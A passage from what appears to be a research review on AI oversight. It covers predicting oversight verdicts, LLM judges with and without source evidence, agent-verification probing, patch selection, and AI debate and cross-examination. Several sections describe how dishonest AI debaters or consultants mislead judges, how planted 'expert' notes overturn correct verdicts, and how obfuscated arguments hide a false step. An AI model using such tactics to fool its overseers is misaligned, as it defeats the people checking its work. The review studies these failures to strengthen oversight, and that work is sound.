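In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) had language models predict, for 657 Chinese civil cases, whether the court upheld each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. The models had instructions but no training on these verdicts. GPT-4o was right on 55.8% of claims when it received the facts as the judge had found them, and on 50.7% when it received only a list of the evidence that the parties submitted. Always answering "fully" would have been right on 38.7%, so GPT-4o's advantage over that rule was about 70% as large with the evidence list as with the judge's facts.

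In one of the cases, about a restaurant's lease, the landlord demanded 142,082 yuan and claimed that the restaurant had not moved out by 7 July. The restaurant submitted a closure request and a chat record to prove that it had closed on 31 May. The judge concluded from the chat record that the restaurant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. The list of evidence describes the chat record by what the restaurant wanted it to prove, which was the opposite of what the judge concluded from it.

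Models could infer some of the judge's findings themselves. Liu and colleagues had models write down the facts they expected the judge to find before predicting the verdict. Across four general-purpose models, this raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 48.2%, closing 38.5% of the gap to the 50.5% they reached with the real findings. The rest of the gap may not all come from missing outside evidence, because a better model might have inferred more from the same input.

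Even with this step, the models often failed to predict that a court would reject claims nobody had visibly opposed. When the defendant submitted no evidence and the court rejected every claim, GPT-4o was right on 30% of claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19%. When the plaintiff won such a case outright, they were right on 88% and 94%. A predictor of oversight verdicts with this pattern would miss most hidden faults, much like the one that accepted all 1,000 patches.

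The true gap may be wider than these figures show, because the models were never given the original files, in which nobody has yet worked out what matters. Liu and colleagues extracted the evidence lists from the published judgments, and their legal experts discarded judgments that described the evidence too vaguely.

### Phrases that give away the verdict

Watson and colleagues tried to measure how much leaked verdicts help a model when researchers have no earlier documents to use instead. They collected 33,158 claims from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. The input for each claim was a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts of about 80 words, both produced by a language model from the published decision. The language model was told not to state the outcome in the summaries, but human experts still found revealing language in 26% of the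 test-set claims.

The models had to predict a win, a loss or another outcome, such as an order to submit more evidence. Watson and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each outcome and averages the three scores. A perfect score is 100. Their best model, a simple classifier trained on verdicts that counts three-word phrases, scored 62. Law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 51 on the same inputs. A far larger language model, which was prompted but not trained on the verdicts, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five.

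The model's apparent advantage over experts at predicting verdicts may come partly from phrases that reveal the outcome. Watson and colleagues trained a model on only 200 phrases that might do so, such as "claimant failed to", out of the 5,000 that the classifier used (4%), and it still scored 56. When they instead removed those 200 phrases and trained on the rest, the score was 61.6, barely below the original. They conclude that models use such phrases when available but can still predict from other useful signals without them.

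Both results depend on the list of 200 phrases, which a language model drew up. In a check on 30 phrases, the model's labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time and a PhD candidate's 67% of the time. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", but a claim for unauthorised deductions from wages is called that before any hearing. So the score of 56 is probably due in part to phrases that don't reveal the outcome. The score of 61.6 is no more reliable as a measure of how well outcomes can be forecast from early documents, because the judge still chose which facts to record, even after the phrases are removed. For example, a summary may mention a missed deadline only because the deadline decided the case.

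Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data to learn the preferences of the sitting justices. For the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases correctly. The Court overturns roughly 70% of the rulings it reviews in a typical term, so 82% is a real but moderate gain over always guessing that it will overturn. Predicting this court is easier in one important way than predicting a trial, because the justices rarely hear witnesses and work mainly from written records and arguments. The same nine people also decide every case.

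Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, predicted summary judgment rulings, which judges make without a trial, from the briefs (written arguments) that parties file beforehand. The most predictive features were citations to earlier cases, including how often a brief cited them and how popular they were in other briefs. These inputs are available before the ruling, but counting citations does not show whether the cited cases support the argument.

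### Could every input have existed before the process ran?

Based on the court studies, this question could serve as a test for any predictor of oversight verdicts. If the answer is no, the predictor's reported accuracy does not show what would happen if developers skipped the oversight process.

Leaks of this kind can be hard to spot. Suppose the reviewer of the refund patches attaches the shop's order records to her log only when a patch crashes. A predictor trained on these logs will learn that an attachment means rejection, and it will do well on held-out logs from the same team. But when the developers use it on new patches that nobody has run, none will have an attachment, so the predictor will accept patches it should reject. The records would be a legitimate input if the developers attached them to every patch before the review. A summary the reviewer wrote afterwards would not be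 a legitimate input, even if it omitted the verdict, because she chose its contents knowing the outcome.

Watson and colleagues warn that a language model may have read a public judgment, or later commentary on it, during its original training, in which case it can recall the verdict instead of predicting it. Developers can guard against this by testing the model on verdicts reached after its training data ends.

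Evidence from the process is still useful for measuring what the process contributes. Developers with full logs can train one predictor on the information available before the review and another on the same information plus the reviewer's findings, then compare them on new cases. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, though with untrained models and imperfect evidence lists. If accuracy is 80% without the findings and 95% with them, skipping the review lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points for that predictor. A stronger predictor might derive some of the findings from the earlier information, so developers would have to repeat the comparison when they change models.

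## What is lost when the judge cannot look things up, run code or inspect results?

Kumar and colleagues compared the verdicts of prompted judges with and without outside evidence on seven public datasets. The judge read each piece of AI-written text once on its own and once with the material it had to be consistent with, such as the article behind a news summary. The instructions were otherwise the same. The house-extension answer, whose error can be detected only by checking the retrieved passages, came from one of these datasets.

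### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims from a dataset in which people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 with the claim alone and between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the three scores without the document differ by only 0.022. The three models cover a narrow range, so this doesn't prove that no model could do better without the document.

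A judge without the source (a blind judge) can wrongly flag many true sentences. On news summaries, a blind Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the false sentences, but also 80% of the true ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the false sentences and 31% of the true ones. At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 sentences were false, the blind judge would flag 813 sentences, 93 of them correctly, and the judge with the article would flag 363, 84 of them correctly.

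A predictor trained on verdicts would learn how rare errors are and flag fewer sentences, but that alone would not help it tell good sentences from bad. If we removed half of the blind judge's flags at random, its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.565 to about 0.53. To do better, a trained predictor would have to learn which features of a summary tend to accompany errors. Kumar and colleagues did not train one to measure how much that would help.

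The researchers checked whether the loss depends on where the evidence lies. Before scoring, they sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence is in the text itself. Adding the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 percentage points when all the evidence was in the text, and raised it by 21 points when all of it was elsewhere. This is consistent with the distinction between derivable and outside evidence, but the relationship is fragile. Excluding two translation datasets on which the source made the judge worse lowers the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.58, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

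Some of these figures also depend on how the researchers matched complaints to errors. For one dataset of answers written from retrieved passages, a second model decided whether each complaint referred to an error that annotators had marked. Measured this way, access to the source raised the share of errors the judge found from 65% to 91%. When a complaint only had to quote the faulty words, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will include the error by accident, even without the source. This problem doesn't affect the results for the 1,100 labelled claims, where the judge only had to say whether each claim was supported.

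Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The advantage of seeing the source mostly held up, but most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed. In particular, measures from information theory did not predict how results varied from item to item, so developers cannot yet use them to calculate how much the judge will lose by not seeing the source in a given case.

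### How much of the source does a judge need?

A judge may need only a short extract of the source. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, instead of the full source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough for the test to miss its threshold. When the researchers instead removed those sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled.

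This suggests that a small addition to a predictor's input could recover most of the loss. But something has to search the full source to find the right sentences. That was easy here because one could tell from the claims which sentences were relevant. In the refund review, however, the reviewer did not know which records mattered until the program crashed.

Giving the judge the wrong extra material can be worse than giving it no extra material. When the judge received a source that belonged to a different answer, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas the right source cut them to 7.5. Adding a correct, human-written summary beside the article also raised the share of true sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated any statement missing from the summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions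 with a single correct answer.

### Revising work on a blind judge's advice

Developers often pass a judge's criticisms back to the system so it can correct its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or certain keywords. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements.

| Feedback before one round of revision | Requirements met afterwards |
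|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| The checking program's list of failures | 90% |

When the systems revised their responses to address the blind judge's complaints, they fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When they were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds of revising from the judge's complaints on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

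This is an extreme case, because the judge did not know what the task was. In a follow-up on the same subset, the judge saw the user's general request but not the specific requirements, and acting on its complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. The results are less clear when the judge lacks only a source. On a question-answering task, complaints from a judge that saw the question but not the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while an instruction to revise that included no complaints lowered it by 3.0. Complaints from a different judge lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

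### Deciding what to inspect

A judge that can gather its own evidence has to know where to look. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied judges of agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing in *VeriCUA*. If an agent was asked to add notes to every slide of a presentation, its screenshots may not show every slide or whether the file was saved.

The VeriCUA judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if all are satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise, a second model called the probe takes control of the computer in the state the agent left it. The probe has instructions to open menus and files without changing them, and after at most 15 steps it returns updated marks and screenshots. The judge then gives a verdict or sends the probe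 out once more.

In the presentation case, one slide without notes is enough to establish failure. The trained judge instructed the probe to find one. A prompted GPT-5.4 instructed it to compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without settling the question. In another case, the agent had to disable Presenter Console. The trained judge gave the menu location of the setting, and the probe checked it in two steps. A baseline judge described the setting without its location, and the probe gave up after nine steps.

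To train the judge, Wang and colleagues took a model with 4 billion parameters and had it imitate about 1,270 transcripts from a larger model, all with correct verdicts. They then used reinforcement learning on 280 desktop tasks, with a program that inspects the computer's final state supplying the ground truth. A correct verdict earned 1.0 without probing and 0.7 with it, while a wrong verdict cost 0.7 without probing and 0.3 with it. If the judge has a probability $c$ of being right from the screenshots alone, its expected reward for answering immediately is

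$$c - 0.7(1 - c) = 1.7c - 0.7$$

Probing can earn at most 0.7, so it is not worthwhile once $c$ exceeds about 82%. The judge therefore learns to investigate only the cases it is unsure about, which is a form of escalation.

The table shows how often verdicts from the same 4-billion-parameter model matched the ground truth on 414 desktop, 100 mobile and 100 web tasks. The average weights the three settings equally.

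| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only (three earlier methods) | 61.8–71.5% | 68.0–73.0% | 51.0–57.8% | 62.5–65.2% |
| Prompted, with probing (earlier method) | 65.3% | 70.3% | 56.3% | 64.0% |
| Prompted, with probing (VeriCUA's loop) | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Trained, with probing (VeriCUA's loop) | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Access to the computer was not enough, since the earlier probing method did no better than the best judge that saw only screenshots. A larger model did not help either, as a prompted GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% in VeriCUA's loop, slightly below the prompted 4-billion-parameter model. Every judge did poorly on the web tasks, where training added only about one point.

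But the judges that saw only screenshots also had no training on verdicts, so comparing them with the trained judge that could probe mixes the effects of probing and training. A further test on the desktop tasks helps to separate the two. With probing switched off, the trained judge was right 74.1% of the time, about the same as the prompted judge that could probe. Allowing the trained judge to probe raised this to 82.0%. This eight-point difference probably overstates the value of inspection, because the judge had learned to answer "uncertain" whenever it needed to inspect something, and those answers presumably counted as wrong when it couldn't probe. A judge trained to work from screenshots alone might close part of the gap.

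When the trained judge later supplied rewards to train another agent, it tried to probe only about 4% of the time, and 81.4% of its verdicts were correct. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, compared with 45.7% when the rewards came from the prompted judge.

### Running tests and reading patches

Software repair is a useful setting for comparing investigation with prediction because researchers can use hidden tests as ground truth. SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection, contains 500 real software problems, and a patch counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests for its problem.

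In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) generated 26 patches for each problem and compared ways of choosing one. Their coding agent solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the problems, which is the most that any method of choosing could solve.

One method used a predictor, a model with 14 billion parameters that the researchers trained on correct and incorrect attempts to say whether a patch was correct. Its score for a patch was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the other method, a second model ran code to explore the program and wrote new tests. The researchers discarded the patches that did worst on the program's existing tests, then ranked the rest by how many of the new tests they passed. As the number of patches grew, both methods levelled off at about the same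 rate of problems solved, 42.8% for the predictor and 43.7% for the tests.

Together they reached 51.0%. The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest predicted scores, then ranks those by

$$s = t + v$$

where $t$ is the number of tests passed and $v$ is the predicted score. Since $v$ lies between 0 and 1, its main role at this stage is to break ties, and ties are common. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the original fault, and others failed even on a correct patch. The predictor has a different weakness, which is that it can be misled by an agent's own remarks. In one incorrect attempt that it accepted, the passages it gave most weight to included the agent's announcement that the fix worked.

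This predictor had far more input than the one in the refund example. It was given the agent's whole record of work, including the output of programs the agent had run, so its input already contained some outside evidence. A version trained on the final patch without the record solved only 37.6% of problems, about three points more than a single attempt. Jain and colleagues suspect that the full version relied heavily on the agent's remarks. The program output may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

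Later work produced better predictors. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on up to 100,000 attempts, again with the full record as input. The predictor doesn't run code itself, but training it required running a great deal of code, because the labels came from running tests on each attempt. The length of record the model could accept also mattered. With room for 32,000 tokens (word fragments), only 12.5% of attempts fitted and the chosen patches solved 67.4% of problems. With room for 256,000, every attempt fitted and the chosen patches solved 74.4%.

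*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison without the record. Its prompted judge, GPT-5, received only the problem description and the final patch. For each of the three studies, the table shows the percentage of problems that the chosen patch solved. Where a study tried several sets of generated tests, the table gives the best result.

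| Model that wrote the patches | One patch, no selection | Chosen by generated tests | Chosen by a score without running code | Input to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym-32B | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | Patch and record |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | Patch and record |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | Patch and record |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 33.6% | 37.1% | Patch only |
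| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 49.0% | 50.2% | Patch only |

Scores that need no new execution did almost as well as generated tests in one case and better in the others. This reflects the quality of the generated tests more than the value of running code, since the hidden tests that decide every case in this table also run the patch. Still, a poor investigation can evidently be less useful than a good prediction, and developers who assume that any executed test is better than a learned score may choose worse patches.

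The results in training are similar. Shum and colleagues trained coding agents with different rewards and then gave them one attempt at each problem. The agent rewarded on tests alone solved 51.8% of problems, and the one rewarded on both tests and the reward model's score solved 54.8%. The agent rewarded on the score alone improved faster at first but did less well later. On four other collections of tasks, it ended within about 1.3 points of the agent trained on tests alone.

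A reward model could be good at choosing the best patch and still be a poor reward for training. Two early reward models improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training progressed steadily with one and collapsed with the other. The one that failed was worse at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole range, and its calibration error was about three times as large.

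### One investigation for many outputs

A judge can use one investigation to grade many outputs. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each program once and write a checklist for the problem, with items such as which class a fix should change. GPT-5 then graded all 16 candidate patches against the checklist without running anything. Choosing patches by these grades solved 40.6% of problems with patches from Qwen3-32B and 54.2% with patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, more than choosing by the generated tests or by GPT-5's direct scores. Each checklist cost about $0.25 to write and $0.003 per patch to apply.

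When the model wrote checklists from the problem description alone, without seeing the program, the results fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The checklists lost their whole advantage over GPT-5's direct scores for Qwen3-32B but kept more than half of it for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, so part of the benefit came from having a checklist at all. With 500 problems, each result has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller drop may be chance.

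The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B to write checklists after exploring the program and, separately, to predict from a patch whether it would pass the hidden tests. The checklist writer led to better choices than the predictor did. The checklist writer was trained on 2,000 examples of exploration, and the predictor on 4,696 labelled patches. Shum and colleagues had far more labelled patches, so a predictor trained on more data might catch up.

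Checklists suit evidence that applies to every patch for the same problem. In the refund review, a checklist could include the fact that some old orders have no currency and require patches to handle them. It could not include the author's claim about the archive program, because the reviewer would have asked about that only after seeing a patch that skipped orders from before 2020.

### When judges investigate and still get it wrong

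Tools do not always improve a judge's verdicts. You et al. compared five investigating judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains on the preference-based ones, where the answers may contain most of what a judge needs.

Agents that can look things up sometimes fail because they stop checking too soon. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to decide whether to take actions such as refunding a duplicate charge. When a written case supplied the facts, the best agents chose correctly 97.7% of the time. When agents had to look up the facts and then take a single action, the best succeeded in 61.1% of cases, and one that had scored 97.7% on the written cases succeeded in 32.1%. The gap doesn't measure investigation alone, because the two sets of cases differ and the interactive ones require every step to be right. But agents usually carried out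 a single action correctly once they had the necessary evidence. Many failures happened earlier, when an agent acted or gave up before it had finished checking.

Judges can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, then asked whether an agent had completed its task. They repeated each case with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across five datasets, adding the note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, but deferred to the supposed expert and failed the agent.

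In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated properly, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating at the first sign that supported the note. A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, still reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

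Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second run without any note, even though the researchers took the majority of three runs each time. Because all four judges had tools, the results do not show whether tools make a judge harder or easier to sway. They do show that developers cannot rely on the evidence alone to correct a misleading hint. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a correct note fixed also fell, from 30% to 12%.

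A predictor that never sees such notes can still learn their effects from the verdicts in its training data. Errors from scattered misleading notes will tend to average out. But if a quick first screening always marks down the same kind of patch, and the investigating judge defers to it, the predictor will learn to reject that kind of patch too. Developers who collect verdicts for training can avoid this by hiding earlier opinions from the judge until it has given its own.

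## What do critics, rebuttals and follow-up questions add to a verdict?

The reviewer of the refund patch questioned its author before she rejected it, and the second answer named the file that decided her verdict. A debate adds an opponent's objections and replies from both sides. A predictor skips these exchanges, and how much it loses depends on which parts of them improve verdicts. Researchers have tested this by adding and removing the opponent, the replies and the judge's questions.

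### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The early experiments hid the evidence from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge could read only their arguments and the short quotations they picked, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancy condition, a single person argued for an answer assigned at random.

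*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports similar debates between language models, with both people and models as judges. Its results in the table are those with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater.

| Judge and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
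| People judging GPT-4 | Not measured | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| A language model judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With GPT-4 as the debater, having an opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 quoted far less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 60% of the time when a person did. An opponent has little to expose when the other side rarely misleads the judge, so this result reflects the weakness of a 2023 model as much as the value of debate.

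Much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote than when they could do both. Judges did better still when debaters could only quote, because free argument helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so the debaters helped mainly by picking out the outside evidence that mattered.

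The judges' mistakes fit this account. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden from the judge. The judges were four language models, the strongest of which was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

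Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same result on contested factual claims for every type of judge, human and model, with debate ahead by up to 19 percentage points. But Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

A harder test compares debate with a judge who answers alone. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both the weakest and the strongest judge did worse. When an article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four still did best when they were given the article.

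Debate helps less when the judge already has all the material. If the article is hidden from the judge, the debaters can supply outside evidence. Otherwise, they can offer only evidence that the judge could derive from the material, which is useful only if the judge would have missed it.

The judges may also have performed worse because developers train language models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 human debates and found that its accuracy rose when it learned to give only the correct answer, but fell when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

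Kenton and colleagues also studied the more realistic case in which the AI system defends its own answer. With a lone consultant, judges were about as likely to agree when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat less accurate when the answer was right.

### What a critic adds when nothing is hidden

Elasky and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2026 models on two kinds of task that a program can grade: 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. A model called the proposer writes a solution. A second copy of it, the critic, writes a reply that accepts or disputes the solution and gives reasons. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer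 defends its solution alone.

The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, and no model has to defend an answer it disagrees with. This makes consultancy a fairer comparison than in the earlier experiments.

The table gives gains in macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. The gain from full debate is relative to consultancy, and the gain from the critic's opening is relative to a judge that sees only the solution. The last column shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

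| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from full debate | Gain from critic's opening | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
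| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 2.3 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three pairs by 14 to 16 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the judge did better in consultancies, which reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, so the safer range is 7 to 16 points. For the other two pairs, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about three to five points.

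In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. For example, if the critic said the program failed on a particular input, the judge would trace the program on that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when given a critique, tending to summarise it instead. Because both of these pairs lacked both advantages, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

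Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than they did in consultancies. Extra argument from the proposer's side did not have this effect. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own solution in the two Qwen pairs, the larger judge did not improve significantly and the smaller judge's macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points.

A judge can derive most of a critic's objections from the solution itself when the solution is visible, so a more capable judge should need the critic less. Elasky and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model. Macro-F1 from the solution alone rose from 66.1 to 80.1, while macro-F1 with the critic's opening stayed at about 85. Without any critic, the larger judge therefore gained about three-quarters of what the critic's opening had added for the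 smaller judge.

Judges in the three pairs that gained also scored within three points of their critics, so on these tasks developers could have used the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the verdict and done almost as well. The judge is still useful as protection against a critic that makes things up, but these experiments did not include critics that tried to mislead.

Errors in the ground truth can make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the solutions marked incorrect, while judges who saw only the solution accepted 30%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range. From 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the correct answer was recorded as nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, so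 the judge's verdict was scored as wrong.

### Do replies and questions change verdicts?

Removing the replies made no measurable difference. In the pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect either. In Khan and colleagues' debates, language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate when the debate went on longer.

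Questions from the judge have not helped in debates so far. Khan and colleagues let some human judges question the debaters between rounds, and those judges were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript. Accuracy fell when a language model asked the questions. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary tests with one model and left questions out of their main experiments. These results all concern single verdicts, and replies may matter more when debaters train on the judge's decisions.

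However, some judges may have reached wrong verdicts because they ended the debate too soon. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. That is about eight of their 154 human debates, and nobody knows how many of those verdicts another round would have corrected.

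Questions may also matter more when there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues found that longer consultancies, in which the judge asks questions between the consultant's arguments, led to more accurate verdicts because dishonest consultants became less convincing. Kenton and colleagues did not find this on their tasks. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to expose what the other side hides, but in a consultancy only the judge does. The refund review resembles a consultancy, so the null results from debates may understate how much its questions helped.

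### When does an answer count as evidence?

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person's follow-up questions justify accepting an AI system's claim. Each question must lead to a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. A question that only asks for clarification may suggest a good check but does not count as evidence.

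Suppose an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person can test the result by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the answers, which takes far less work than redoing the original multiplication. A wrong result passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most one time in 32.

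Other claims are harder to check this way. If a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random finds the fault 5% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes 59 such checks, so going through all 20 would be quicker. More checks also give a correct claim more chances to be rejected by mistake. A person who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time would accept a correct claim 90% of the time after five checks, but only about 30% after 59.

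The refund reviewer could check the author's second answer by opening a file. But she could not have quantified her chance of catching a false answer, so the guarantees of Zhang and colleagues would not apply to her review. In their simulations, which used language models in both roles, the answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

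### Questioning an earlier copy

A debater can also evade questions by changing what its words mean. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, when there are only four. If the opponent disputes either count, the debater can defend it by listing 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each defence works separately because the debater decides only after the challenge whether "between" includes the endpoints.

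*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), which followed research at OpenAI, introduced cross-examination to prevent this. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate and quotes the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which count the opponent will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, cross-examination expands the class of questions that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, where the supporting argument may be exponentially long.

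A reviewer can return an AI system to an earlier point and question it again, which she cannot do with a human author. If an AI system wrote the refund patch, she could ask several copies separately which file issues the old refunds. If their answers differed, at least one would be wrong. Matching answers would be weaker evidence that the answer is right, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The tests of judges' questions described above do not measure the value of this method, because the debaters who answered had seen the whole debate.

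### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a consistent debater can defeat questioning with an obfuscated argument, one with a false step that nobody can find. Suppose $N$ is the product of two different large primes. Both debaters can quickly tell that $N$ is not prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but nobody has published a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. The debater splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of $N$ into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. One of those statements is false, but the opponent cannot tell which without finding the factor. The opponent picks a half to dispute, the debater splits it in the same way, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds, an opponent who guesses each time has about a one-in-a-million chance of still disputing a range that contains the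 factor.

A judge who knows the Miller–Rabin test would not be fooled by this example, but most subjects have no such test. In experiments on physics problems, researchers found they could build such arguments for every question they used. The honest debater can only say that there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and a judge who checks a few steps of either argument will usually find no error.

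### How prover-estimator debate works

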